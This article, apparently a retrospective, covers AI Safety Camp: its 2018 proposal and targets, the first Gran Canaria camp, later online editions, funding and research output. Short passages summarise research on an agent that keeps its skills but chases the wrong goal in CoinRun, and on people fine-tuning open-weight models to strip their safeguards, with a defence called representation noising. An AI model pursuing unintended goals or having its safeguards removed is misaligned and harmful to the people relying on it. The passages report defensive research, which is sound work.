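# AI Safety Camp: the 2018 founding proposal and what the camps achieved

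## What did the founders propose in 2018, and what did they say would follow?

AI Safety Camp is a part-time programme in which newcomers to AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, spend a few months on a project in a small team. The founders paired this research with "AI strategy", the study of policy and governance for advanced AI. Volunteers proposed the camp in February 2018 and first ran it that April on the Spanish island of Gran Canaria. By its eleventh edition, in 2026, the camp was online and several times larger. Before the first camp, the founders wrote down what they expected it to produce, with numbers and deadlines, so readers can compare the plan with the result.

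### The field in 2017 and 2018

Few organisations had a sizeable AI safety team. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) counted more than 50 organisations with some kind of AI safety programme in 2016, which together spent only about $6.6 million. In 2014 the total was $1.75 million, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford did almost all the work. At the end of 2016 MIRI was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. The industry figures are loose estimates from conversations, but even if they were doubled, DeepMind's team would be no larger than eight.

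Nobody had an exact count of AI safety researchers in 2017. That year, the blogger toonalfrink estimated about 50 in *Announcing AASAA*. Benjamin Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, later estimated about 30 for the same year, a figure cited in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, including policy and advocacy staff as well as technical researchers. Only 11 of the 70 technical groups it lists date from 2017 or earlier.

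toonalfrink had met many people who were willing to change careers to work on AI safety but could not make the move. They had to learn each idea from the paper that introduced it, usually with no one to answer questions, and they had no assurance that their work would be good enough to get funding. toonalfrink's solution was an online course, later named RAISE. Two of the camp's founders helped with it, and they saw the camp as the step after such a course.

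Both projects rested on the belief that the field was "talent-constrained", meaning it lacked capable people more than it lacked money. The evidence for this was thin, and when a reader asked for some, toonalfrink could offer only a statement from November 2015. Another reader had the impression, from a single conversation, that PhD places in the area were very competitive. That would suggest a shortage of places, at least at the junior level, in which case a training camp may mostly change who fills them.

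### The founders and their aims

The idea came from Linda Linsefors, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had studied AI and AI safety online for about a year. In a retrospective co-written after the first camp, Linsefors (2018) recalled that she wanted to find AI safety researchers to work with. In November 2017 she looked for them at a London conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money and time. Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student at Imperial College, overheard her describing a research retreat and joined in. She then met Remmelt Ellen, operations manager of Effective Altruism Netherlands, and they set up a Facebook group and a form for registering interest. Nandi Schoots, a data scientist trained in pure mathematics, and David Kristoffersson, a former project manager at Ericsson, found the group and came to the first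 organisers' call. The core team took a week to form.

On 2 February 2018 Kristoffersson posted the team's plan, *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Ellen reposted it the same day on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum as *Proposal for the AI Safety Research Camp* (2018). The plan listed these five and a sixth organiser, a freelance alignment researcher who ran a shared house on Gran Canaria. Most of the six were in a similar position to the people they hoped to recruit. Linsefors, for example, was working on network analysis in Sweden and hoped to move to AI safety full time.

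They described the camp as an "on-ramp" for future researchers and gave it four specific aims:

1. To get people started on concrete research work that should lead to papers for publication.
2. To address the shortage of experts available to train or organise aspiring researchers, by using the experts' time efficiently.
3. To create a clear path from "interested/concerned" to "active researcher".
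4. To test a new method for "bootstrapping talent-constrained research fields", that is, for growing a field out of a small existing community.

The founders did not settle whether research output or new researchers mattered more. In describing the camp, they wrote that "the goal is primarily research output". Further down, defending their preference for modest projects, they said they were optimising "at least partly" for the creation of new researchers. A camp could achieve one goal without the other, since a team might write a forgettable paper and its members might still go on to careers in the field.

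### How the camp would run

The founders planned for about 20 people to work in teams of three to five across four topics: agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how an idealised agent should reason and decide), machine learning safety, policy and strategy, and human values.

Participants would bring their own project ideas. Advisors, experienced researchers from AI safety and strategy organisations, would comment on the ideas and help each team narrow its project to a single question it could answer in the time available. From April to July the teams would work online for five to ten hours a week, with members mostly choosing their own hours and meeting weekly to share progress. In July or August everyone would meet for two weeks of full-time work, probably in the UK, and turn the exploratory results into first drafts. The advisors would then read the drafts and suggest improvements,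 as peer reviewers do.

On those figures, each participant would do about a month of full-time work, about half of it at the camp. The founders reasoned that people can explore a question in their spare hours, but that finishing a project takes intensive communication, which is easier in person. They also thought that people with jobs or degree courses could plan around a fixed fortnight.

The demand on experts was much smaller. An advisor would give one or two sessions of several hours while the team was choosing its project, and about the same again when the draft was ready, so five teams would need between ten and twenty sessions. The founders expected advisors to work less closely with participants than a supervisor does with a PhD student, partly to save the advisors' time and partly so that participants would learn to work independently. This arrangement was their only answer to the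 shortage in the second aim.

The founders planned an event in Gran Canaria from 12 to 22 April as a small test of the design, but so many people applied that it became the full camp. Two funders had already covered accommodation and meals, as well as travel for people on low incomes.

McGrath and colleagues illustrated their plan with an imaginary project. Several applicants are interested in interruptibility, the problem of building an AI system that lets people stop it. They read one another's proposals, form a team and decide to test several approaches in a gridworld, a simple simulated world of squares used to study how a learning program behaves. DeepMind had recently published a set of gridworlds for safety problems. The advisors identify the most promising parts of the plan and the flaws that make some approaches unworkable. The team starts coding in a public repository, which its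 members can later use to show employers their engineering skills. They find that they need a new gridworld, and their advisor puts them in touch with an engineer at DeepMind, who gives them tips. At the camp they fix technical problems that they couldn't solve while working remotely, write a draft and present it. The advisors suggest how to make it clearer. The team submits it to a workshop on aligned AI at NIPS 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and the workshop accepts it.

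The story is an illustration, and everything in it goes right. It shows that the founders pictured success as a workshop paper extending published work. The advisor also makes an introduction to someone inside a laboratory, a task not included in the budget of sessions. A newcomer working alone would have found such an introduction hard to get.

### The three targets

The founders did not expect every group to succeed, since "research progress is hard to predict". But they committed to three outcomes for the summer camp, not the April test.

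| Deadline | Expected outcome | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| End of the camp | Three of five groups have initial results and a promising first draft | The expert advisors |
| Within six months | Three or more promising draft papers exist | "The research community" |
| Within one year | Three or more participants have funding or research roles in AI safety or strategy | No one named |

The first two targets depend on the word "promising", which the founders never defined. At the end of the camp, the advisors would be the judges, and some of them had helped shape the projects and might favor them. Six months later, the research community would be the judge, but it has no procedure for judging drafts. The founders could have required acceptance at a workshop, as in their own example, or a score from outside reviewers, but they did neither. No target requires publication, even though the first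 aim was about papers for publication. The six-month target also adds little to the end-of-camp one, because three drafts that pleased the advisors in August could count again in February unchanged, as long as somebody in the field liked them.

A role or a grant is easier to verify than a promising draft, but the one-year target counts anyone who finds a research post after attending, whether or not they would have found one anyway. McGrath himself had already arranged an internship at FHI by the time the proposal appeared, and the founders listed such internships among the destinations for participants. A participant with similar plans would have counted towards the three. The founders set no minimum for the size of a grant or the length of a role, and their list of destinations ranged from full-time posts to independent remote research.

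Three people out of 20 is a modest number for a group that had chosen to apply and been selected. But in a field of 30 to 50 researchers, three more would mean growth of 6 to 10 per cent from one volunteer-run summer, provided they joined because of the camp.

### Risks and longer hopes

The founders worried most about the choice of research question. A team with a month of work from each member needs a question that allows quick progress, lies close to existing work and can be divided among several people. Hard conceptual problems meet almost none of these criteria. McGrath and colleagues conceded that the format would therefore favour incremental research, which extends existing work, over the search for new approaches. They accepted this because published safety papers end with long lists of open questions that nobody had taken up, and because people who learned to do research on such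 questions could move on to riskier work later. The first reason is easy to check against the papers, but the second is a prediction about careers, which a target with a one-year deadline could hardly test.

The founders were also unsure how much help advisors would give. Informal enquiries suggested that experienced researchers would help at the beginning and end, but that getting them to commit to ongoing help would be harder. They planned to ask for help only at those two points, so a team that went wrong in the months between might have no one to point it out.

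If the camp worked, the founders hoped to hold it every year. They also thought organisers could take the model to places with no AI safety research community, such as China. Experienced coordinators and advisors would work with local volunteers, and the camp would give interested people a place to find one another. The founders expected effective altruists to face the same problem whenever they took up another neglected subject, and they offered the camp as a way to grow a small research community. All of this depended on the fourth aim, testing the method, for which they set no separate target.

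### The objection from universities

Readers of the LessWrong post welcomed the plan or asked about dates, and none argued against it. A serious challenge came a few months later, in the comments on the announcement of the second camp, planned for that October near Prague. Attendance was free, and a reader asked who was paying. The money came from the first camp's leftover funds, a private donor and an application to an effective altruist grant scheme. After learning this, the reader objected to the source of the money, though not to the camp.

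The reader argued that public bodies already pay for research training. PhD grants across Europe exist to find talented people, and the European Research Council has schemes for high-risk projects. The reader saw no reason to assume that the Belgian or German research foundations would turn AI safety down, and said that anyone who believed so should produce the rejected applications. If donors wanted more people in the field, they could invite established academics to propose projects and hire junior researchers, who would then have systematic guidance and a route to publication that policymakers respect. In the reader's view, money given to do the most good should go to a camp only if evidence showed that it had a better chance of outstanding results than ordinary academic research.

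Ellen replied that he would agree if public money took no more time to get than private donations, but he guessed it would take far more. Public grantmakers would need a long explanation of why the problem mattered, and a camp with no university behind it had little standing with them. Meanwhile, effective altruist donors had set aside tens of millions of dollars for alignment research and were short of people to spend it on. Another commenter compared the camp to an early speculative investment, which comes before mainstream acceptance, and added that the largest donor in the area was too big to consider grants this small.

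These replies explain why the organisers did not apply for public money, but they do not provide the evidence requested. Almost none existed in mid-2018, when only one camp had been held. The 2018 targets would not have provided it either, because they did not compare the camp with anything else. But the reader's alternative required senior academics who worked on AI safety and had time to supervise, whom the field lacked.

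The founders presented the camp as a way for people unsure about research to try it without spending years on a PhD or master's degree. They said they did not see it as a full replacement for either.

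## Did the first camp meet the targets?

The camp that opened in Las Palmas on 12 April 2018 was larger than the test the founders had planned, but it gave participants less time than the summer camp would have. It replaced the summer camp, and the organisers still worked towards the same targets.

### How the test became the camp

The organisers originally planned to hold the main event in July, in Berlin or the UK. Maia Pasek, who died before the camp began, suggested Gran Canaria, which seemed a cheap and attractive place for a pilot. Greg Colbourn, one of the donors, booked a flat for 12. About 32 people applied in February, most with good applications, so the organisers booked a whole hostel and brought the July camp forward to April.

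They lost three months of planning time because of this. Linsefors thought the rush had made the team focus on what mattered most, but it also led to expensive mistakes. The organisers hurried out documents and spent too little time comparing venues. Their internal review of lessons learned was 14 pages long.

The teams prepared online for about six weeks instead of the planned three months or so, and then met for ten days instead of two weeks. Each team decided how to prepare. Some divided up the reading, and others wrote research proposals and sent them to senior researchers. The camp's timetable set aside three days for research alone and four for research alongside talks, presentations or support sessions. If participants prepared for the five to ten hours a week in the original proposal, each did two to three weeks of full-time work in total, compared with about a month under the founders'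 plan.

The support sessions were meant to help stuck teams make progress. In one kind, participants talked through their research problems in pairs. In another, called a Hamming circle, people from different teams helped one another with the biggest obstacle each faced. A few participants found the sessions surprisingly useful, but the sessions took up daylight hours that teams wanted for research, and Linsefors recommended making them optional and moving them to the evening. Two experienced workshop mentors were also there to help with personal difficulties or conflicts within teams, but they had little to do because everyone got along.

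### Attendance, money and feedback

The organisers' two sets of figures differ slightly. Linsefors reported 32 applicants and 25 acceptances, but four of those accepted couldn't come, leaving 21. AI Safety Camp's statistics for each edition list 31 applicants, 27 acceptances and 20 participants. On either count, the organisers accepted more than three-quarters of applicants, so tough selection explains little of the first camp's results.

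The camp cost €11,572, or about €579 for each of 20 participants. The total excludes some items the organisers paid for themselves and the value of their volunteered time. Lotta and Claes Linsefors gave €4,000, Colbourn €3,430, MIRI €3,223 and the Centre for Effective Altruism €2,961. About €2,100 was left over for the next camp.

All 20 participants filled in a feedback form. On what appears to be a five-point scale, they gave the camp as a whole 4.75, their fellow participants 4.6, the research sprint 4.5 and their own team 4.3. The preparation phase scored 3.59, team formation 3.39 and the food 3.3. According to the timetable, they filled in the form on the day of departure, after ten days of living and working together. The scores are good evidence that they enjoyed the camp, but they could not yet know whether their research would prove useful.

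### What went wrong

The low score for team formation fits the organisers' own account. They accepted people on condition that they found a team, which left applicants unsure whether they were coming. The organisers also tried to choose the people, topics and teams at the same time. One team of five split into two groups because one of its topics was too small for five people, and Linsefors afterwards recommended a limit of four per team.

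Advisors were a more serious problem, because the founders were relying on short sessions with them to get around the shortage of experts. Many senior researchers were slow to answer even the first email. Waiting until teams had chosen their topics risked getting replies too late to be useful, but writing earlier meant asking people who might not specialise in those topics. The organisers had no time to work out a strategy, and the teams ended up contacting advisors themselves. Some got feedback on their proposals from established safety researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans. The experience suggests that a few hours of an expert's time were harder to get than the founders' informal enquiries had led them to expect. The design might still have worked with another three months of preparation, because the organisers could have started asking earlier.

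Most of the original organisers were exhausted by the end of the first camp and were not going to lead a second one any time soon. Several participants took over and began organising the Prague camp with the Czech effective altruism association. None of the 2018 targets covered participants becoming organisers, but without these new organisers there might have been no second camp that year.

### First drafts and promising papers

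In the June 2018 retrospective, Linsefors restated only two of the three targets. She left out the first target, which was to have first drafts from three teams at the end of the camp, and dropped the six-month deadline from the second.

The camp probably missed the first target. The teams presented their research on the last working day, but some weeks later Linsefors named only one team that was writing a paper, so it seems unlikely that three teams had promising drafts in April. She also didn't mention any advisor reading a draft at the end of the camp, so it is unclear whether anyone judged the drafts as the target required.

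The deadline for the second target was October 2018. Linsefors said it was too soon to tell but that success was "looking plausible", because one paper was in preparation and one team had funding. The funding shows that a donor thought the team's work was worth continuing, but the target required drafts.

The best evidence for what came later is AI Safety Camp's output log, a public spreadsheet where the camp asks people to enter papers, posts and software from each edition. The log has three entries for the first camp, two of them from named teams.

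| Team | Reported soon after the camp | In the output log |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AF | Writing a paper | Paper at NeurIPS 2021 |
| Gridworld | Blog post written, code in preparation | Software with a write-up |
| Bounded rationality | Funding from Paul Christiano | Nothing |
| The remaining two | No specific result | Nothing |

The third entry is a personal post by Justin Shovelain, Michael Aird and possibly others about improving the future by influencing how benevolent, intelligent and powerful different actors are. Shovelain estimated that about a quarter of the work on it was part of the camp.

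The gridworld team came close to matching the example in the founders' proposal. McGrath was one of its four members. The team worked on side effects, the damage a system may do while carrying out its task, and planned to submit its code to DeepMind's collection of safety gridworlds. It produced software and a web page rather than a workshop paper. Krakovna included this work in a list of AI safety resources, and a later conference paper cited it. Someone in the field evidently found it useful, so a generous judge might count it as one of the three promising drafts.

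Publications from the first camp were slow to arrive. In 2019 the organisers applied for money for their fourth camp to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within the effective altruism community. In the application, quoted in the fund's *August 2019* (2019) grant report, they counted two conference papers from all the camps so far. These are probably the two papers in the output log from the second and third camps, which were presented at a workshop that year. If so, the first camp had no conference paper 16 months after it ended.

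One paper and one software write-up fall short of the three drafts in the second target, but the camp may still have met it, because a draft did not have to be published to count. Each team wrote a short summary of its work and plans, but the log includes none of these summaries. It also has nothing from the bounded rationality team, which had money to continue. A team could have shown a promising draft to a few researchers in autumn 2018 and then abandoned it, leaving no public trace. The surviving evidence points to one or two drafts that would count.

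### The paper that came out of the camp

James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse made up the Safe AF team. According to the output log, they began their paper at the camp, published it in December 2020, and had it accepted for a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) in 2021. They thanked the camp's organisers and funders, and the separate Foundational Research Institute, for supporting the project.

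*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies programs that learn by trial and error in settings where other people can predict their behaviour. One example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, so other drivers don't know which to expect. Careful driving will probably look better, since it prevents accidents and adds little time to journeys. But once a whole fleet is known for its caution, human drivers start cutting in, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The result depends on the car's policy, its general rule for choosing actions, as well as on the action it takes. Standard theory for this kind of learning assumes that only the situation and the action matter.

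The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that holds a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the second box. In the paper's version, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent takes only the closed box. Taking only the closed box then pays 10*p* on average, and taking both pays 5 more, whatever the value of *p*. Yet the agent's average reward over all its choices is 5 + 5*p*, which rises from 5 if it always takes both boxes to 10 if it always takes only the closed one.

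Many learning programs keep a running estimate of each action's reward and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, such a program keeps estimating a higher reward for taking both boxes than for taking one. If it continues to try both options and settles on a policy, it must settle on taking both, which is the worse policy. Bell and colleagues proved more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, a learner of this type can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one where every action taken is the best available given that the learner follows that policy. They also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and outcomes change smoothly with the policy.

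Some learners never reach a ratifiable policy, however. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will choose and waits there. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose by tossing a fair coin. A common type of learner almost always picks whichever option currently looks better, so it can never settle on a coin toss. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three options in which even learners that can mix their choices almost surely fail to settle, because learning pushes them away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they get close.

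The project brought an old philosophical problem into a field that had largely ignored it and proved some of the first basic results, whereas the founders had expected incremental research. It also took more than two years to publish, which supports the founders' view that conceptual questions don't suit a short camp.

### Funding and research roles within a year

Linsefors wrote that the camp had met the one-year target in less than a month. The main evidence was that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the bounded rationality team money to continue its work. She did not report the amount or how many people it supported. If three members received it, the target was met. But the teams averaged about four people, and one team had split in two, so fewer than three could have received it.

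She also reported that at least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and that eight others felt more motivated or confident about research. Neither of these outcomes is a grant or a research role. She noted that many of the remaining participants were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before the camp.

Linsefors herself may be the third person. In August 2018 the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a weekend workshop for its own research interns and MIRI's. CHAI (2018) listed her among the MIRI participants, which suggests that she was an intern at MIRI four months after the camp. She was not on the team Christiano funded, so if at least two people shared his grant, she would bring the total to at least three. The target covered researchers who took part in the project, which would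 include her because she did research at the camp as well as organising it. The camp therefore probably met this target, although one of those counted would be a founder who had already been hoping to work on AI safety full time.

The organisers tracked participants' careers only informally. In the 2019 grant application, they said past camps had sped up several people's entry into the field, but they called these examples anecdotal and were still planning a larger survey.

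Skalse's first known grant came too late to count. The Long-Term Future Fund paid him $10,000 on 31 August 2019, four months after the one-year deadline. He was about to begin the last year of his undergraduate degree at Oxford, and wanted money for computing power and for living there during the vacations so that he could improve his machine learning skills. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who explained the decision, based it mainly on a paper Skalse had co-written about mesa-optimisers, trained systems that pursue goals of their own. Habryka did not mention the camp among his reasons.

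## What did the later camps change, and what research came out of them?

The participants who took over from the exhausted founders changed little at first. At AISC2, near Prague in October 2018, teams again chose their own topics, prepared online and met for ten days. AISC3, in Madrid the following spring, worked much the same way. The organisers planned AISC4 for Toronto in May 2020, but the pandemic forced them to hold it online. Only one edition has met in person since, a small invitation-only retreat near Prague in October 2022.

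| Edition | Place | People | Teams | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC2, 2018 | Near Prague | 27 | 10 | €14,762 |
| AISC3, 2019 | Madrid | 28 | 9 | about €20,986 |
| AISC4, 2020 | Online | 24 | 6 | $11,162 |
| AISC5, 2021 | Online | 22 | 6 | $10,191 |
| AISC6, 2022 | Online | 45 | 13 | $3,013 |
| AISC7, 2022 | Near Prague | 11 | 3 | about $24,300 |
| AISC8, 2023 | Online | 79 | 14 | $31,433 |
| AISC9, 2024 | Online | 146 | 29 | $93,760 |
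| AISC10, 2025 | Online | 187 | 31 | – |
| AISC11, 2026 | Online | – | at least 27 | – |

Most of these figures come from AI Safety Camp's statistics. From AISC8 on, the number of people includes both project leads and team members. The statistics list 12 teams for AISC5, which would mean fewer than two people per team, but AI Safety Camp described six when that edition ended. They list 16 teams for AISC8, but AI Safety Camp reported 14, which matches the number of project leads. The costs for Prague and Madrid include food and lodging, while those for AISC8 and AISC9 are almost entirely stipends and exclude the organisers' salaries.

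Meeting online cut the cost per person from €750 in Madrid to $465 in 2020, and the organisers no longer had to find accommodation for everyone, but it didn't ease the shortage of advisors.

### From advisors to project leads

At the Prague camp, the founders' plan to save experts' time through short advisor sessions worked for some teams. In the feedback that AI Safety Camp collected, one participant praised three advisors for very helpful comments "in surprisingly much detail". Another had hoped for more support from senior researchers after being told at the interview to expect it. A third wrote that advice on AI strategy was especially hard to find. Participants rated the choice of topics 3.19, down from 4.17 at the first camp. One complained that many topics only described an interesting area, and wanted every team to start from a clear research question.

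For AISC6, mentors chose the topics, so each team started with a question that a more experienced researcher thought worth asking. This brought in expert knowledge at the step where the founders had most feared mistakes. Applications rose from 39 to 229, but the number of willing mentors limits how many projects a camp like this can have, and most applicants did not get in.

From AISC8, the organisers largely did without established mentors. People now apply to lead their own projects, and for the 2026 edition AI Safety Camp asked only for an idea and "some research experience". The organisers comment on every proposal, help applicants improve their plans and publish the ones they accept. Each lead then interviews people who want to join, picks a team and works with them on the project, for about three months in recent editions. Linsefors argued that leading a project is much easier than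 general mentoring, and that leads are happy to give their time in exchange for help with their projects. There are also far more potential leads than well-known mentors. The organisers admitted 14 leads in 2023, 24 in 2024 and 31 in 2025, at least nine of whom had attended an earlier camp.

This removed most of the demand on experts but gave the organisers more work. In 2024 AI Safety Camp described individual feedback on proposals as its biggest bottleneck. Only two organisers ran AISC9, which had 159 participants by their own count. The new format also weakened the check on research questions, because the person who chose the question could be almost as new to the field as the rest of the team.

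### From four topics to street campaigns

The founders' four topics were all areas of research, but later camps took on a wider range of projects. By AISC6, one team was writing a tabletop role-playing game about an AI takeover. At AISC8, another team wrote short stories about how people might lose control of AI, and one participant studied what the Islamic idea of a gift economy could contribute to AI safety.

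AISC9 had a separate area for projects that aimed to restrict AI development. Its two organisers could each admit projects without the other's agreement. Ellen had come to believe that nobody could make artificial general intelligence safe, and accepted only projects meant to stop AI progress. Linsefors thought a technical solution was probably possible but would take more time, and she accepted most of the other projects. AISC9 had four projects on restricting development, and AI Safety Camp hoped to have 15 at the next edition if donors paid for them.

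At AISC10, one team designed a course on legal liability for AI systems, and another studied where governments could intervene in the supply chain for AI training. Members of a third team handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months and, by their own account, talked to thousands of people. Applicants to AISC11 could choose a project to start a YouTube channel, one to unite artists, teachers and religious leaders who oppose AI harms, or one to recruit local organisers for nonviolent resistance. They could also choose to work on interpretability, which studies the inner workings of trained models, or on methods for monitoring AI agents.

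The 2018 targets don't fit the campaigning projects, which aren't meant to produce papers. The wider scope also made the camp harder to explain to donors. When a commenter asked whether funders could pay for technical research alone, the organisers replied that they spent more than half their time on work that served every team. They also feared that separate fundraising would cause conflict within the camp.

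### What the teams found

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau and others from AISC5, is the most prominent paper in AI Safety Camp's output log. It studies how programs that learn by trial and error behave in unfamiliar situations. In the video game CoinRun, the team trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the program ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. It had kept its abilities but was pursuing the wrong goal. This is more worrying than simply failing, because a capable system pursuing the wrong goal could do real damage.

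Researchers had discussed this danger in theory, and the team wanted to demonstrate it explicitly. The paper appeared in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Before that, Rohin Shah had summarised the work in his alignment research newsletter, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had covered it under the title "We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment". The experiments show that the failure can happen, but the games are too simple to show how often it would happen in larger systems.

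Another AISC5 team worked on learning without dangerous mistakes. Their program could query a safe mentor for an action, and it evaluated each action using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward. They tested it in a small gridworld surrounded by cliffs. It gradually stopped querying the mentor, which chose safe moves at random, and did better than the mentor without ever going over a cliff. Michael Cohen, who advised the team, had earlier helped develop a version that had the desired safety properties in theory but needed too much computation for anything except very simple environments. The team's version needed less computation, though the gridworld was also a very simple environment. The Long-Term Future Fund later gave the project $3,000.

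Some participants came back to work on related problems. Domenic Rosati, a member of the team Pfau led at AISC8, returned for AISC9 with a project on models whose weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, are public. Anyone who has the weights can train such a model further and remove its safeguards. Rosati and his colleagues wrote two papers on how to prevent this. In the second, they proposed "representation noising", which disrupts the information inside the model that harmful training would build on, and they concluded that it was effective. Defences of this kind are difficult because an attacker who holds the weights can keep trying different ways of training the model, including ones the designers never tested.

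Benjamin Kolb took a similar route. At AISC8 he joined a team studying soft optimisation, which means limiting how hard a system pursues a goal that may be slightly wrong. The team concluded that a system with well-calibrated beliefs about the true goal loses nothing by pursuing it fully, but that mistaken starting assumptions can lead to very bad results. A researcher who had worked on the same subject thought the team's post was a little weaker than one of his own that had taken nine weeks and that he didn't consider quite good enough to publish. He estimated that the team had spent 24 person-weeks on its post, while a team member put the figure at 12 to 15, with much of that time spent learning the subject.

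Two years later, Kolb led a team that tested the idea in practice, in a project that AI Safety Camp summarised after AISC10. They built versions of a quantiliser, a program that chooses at random from the better actions that some trusted policy might take, instead of always taking the best one. The quantilisers did better than the usual alternative, which is to penalise a system for straying from the trusted policy, in both of the team's tests, one of which used a language model. The team had trouble finding suitable tests, so the result rests on those two.

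The project that attracted the most money began at AISC8, where Koen Holtman led a team that wrote draft text for the technical standards supporting the European Union's AI Act. The text was mostly about how makers of general-purpose AI should analyse and manage risks. Holtman and some of the team's outside collaborators sat on the committee writing the standards, so they could propose the text themselves. The project became an organisation, AI Standards Lab. Ariel Gil, one of the team, said in January 2025 that the European standards would be "a lot weaker" without it, though he was judging his own organisation's work.

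AI Safety Camp's *Funding Case* for the eleventh edition lists about $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began at a camp. Holtman's project received $594,000, a project arguing that general AI can never be safe received $305,000, and an AISC3 team modelling cooperation between AI developers received $240,000. These three received more than four-fifths of the total, so most of the roughly 130 teams raised little or nothing.

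### Published papers and first drafts

The founders had hoped that three in five teams would produce promising first drafts. At that rate, the 49 teams in the first six camps would have produced about 29. The output log lists seven papers from those teams, or one for every seven teams, including a paper by an AISC5 team that is filed under AISC7.

Publishing a paper is harder than meeting the founders' target, which was a first draft that impressed an advisor on the last day of camp. A published paper also has to get past reviewers, and someone has to keep working on it after the team breaks up. Many teams posted their results on LessWrong or a similar site instead. The log lists at least one paper, post or piece of software for 28 of the 49 teams, or nearly three in five. But this is a looser standard than the founders', since some of the software came with no written results and one post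 owed little to the camp. There were probably well over seven promising drafts, though nobody seems to have judged them as the founders intended.

The log lists five complete papers from three of the 43 teams in AISC8 and AISC9. Two were still under review when they were added to the log. During the camp's 2024 fundraising appeal, a critic pointed out that all but two of the papers the camp advertised dated from 2021 or earlier. Ellen replied that the organisers had never pushed participants towards selective journals or conferences. The first of the founders' aims in 2018 had been research that should lead to papers, but Ellen regarded papers as a sanity check on a programme meant to help newcomers learn by doing.

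### How funders judged the camp

The Long-Term Future Fund paid $25,000 towards the Madrid camp. In the fund's April 2019 grant report, Oliver Habryka wrote that he had heard broadly good things from past participants, and that the camp seemed to encourage rigorous reasoning and clear explanation. Europe also had few other openings for people who wanted to work on alignment. He was not sure whether he had seen significant results from the earlier camps, but thought this might be because he had lost touch with the European community.

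He worried most about conflict between people living and working together, which had apparently spoiled earlier camps for many participants. He also feared that if the camp became the centre of alignment work in Europe and wasn't good enough, it could cause lasting problems there. He recommended the grant because the cost was small compared with the benefit he expected.

The fund later declined to support the camp. In a discussion of the 2024 appeal, Habryka said he had looked at the project leads and their teams for what he believed was the 2023 edition, and was unexcited about almost all of them. The new format made the leads more important, and he thought they were much weaker than in earlier years. He considered funding only the projects he liked, but there were too few. He remained happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps, but did not think he could infer much about the new ones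 from their record.

Linsefors told critics that she accepted any project with a reasonable plan, consistent assumptions and no great risk of harm, provided its lead could explain how it might reduce the danger from AI. She suspected that the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet, and believed that people would find it only if they could follow their own ideas. She added that participants were adults and could read the plans before they applied.

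Habryka was judging the average project, but under Linsefors's approach a few successes could justify the rest. Holtman's standards project was part of the 2023 edition, and other funders later gave it nearly $600,000. Habryka did not name the projects he liked, so Holtman's may have been one of them.

After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major source of effective altruist funding, collapsed in November 2022, the camp's organisers did not pay the stipends they had promised for AISC7. In January 2024 they announced that they were running AISC9 without funds and would not run another edition unless donors paid for it. They raised just enough for a budget version of AISC10, but were not paid for their work on AISC9. In December 2024 they appealed again, this time for AISC11. With $15,000 they would support ten projects without running a full camp, with $40,000 they could host 25 projects,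 and with $300,000 they could host 40 and pay stipends.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a larger grant for the camp of $200,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn, $110,000 of it only if other donors gave matching amounts. Twelve evaluators worked in three groups, and a group of three that focused on freedom recommended the whole sum. The main group of six recommended nothing for the camp, but $289,000 for MATS, a more selective research programme with well-known mentors. Two of the three evaluators in the freedom group let the fund publish their names: Nell Watson, who had led projects at the camp, and Zvi Mowshowitz, whose earlier praise of the camp the organisers quoted in their appeals. The fund did not publish individual recommendations, so it isn't clear how either of them judged the camp.

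Early in 2026, while AISC11 was running, the organisers were raising money for a twelfth edition. They put the basic cost at $126,000, including salaries, and could still claim up to $90,000 of Tallinn's matching money by the end of March. They wanted to develop more projects aimed at slowing AI down, and planned to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously before accepting them.

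## How many people became AI safety researchers because of the camps?

In the appeal for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp counted 43 jobs in AI safety taken by alumni and 10 organisations founded by them. Its list of positions has 29 jobs, at least 16 founders, seven internships, four scholars at FHI and a contract at Anthropic, so the 43 seems to include some positions that aren't ordinary jobs. The organisers listed only the positions they knew about, and said that many more alumni were active in other ways, such as PhDs or independent research. They included a job at OpenAI, although they thought positions there did more harm than good. They named three of the ten organisations as having grown out of conversations at the camp.

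A list like this can't show how many of these people needed the camp. Applicants were already interested in AI safety and the field was growing quickly, so many of them would probably have found work in it anyway. In the discussion of Remmelt Ellen's *We don't want to post again* (2025), John Salter suggested that funders would want to know what attendees would have been doing otherwise. Answering that question requires estimating the number of conversions, meaning people who would not have become AI safety researchers without the camp.

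### The Arb assessment

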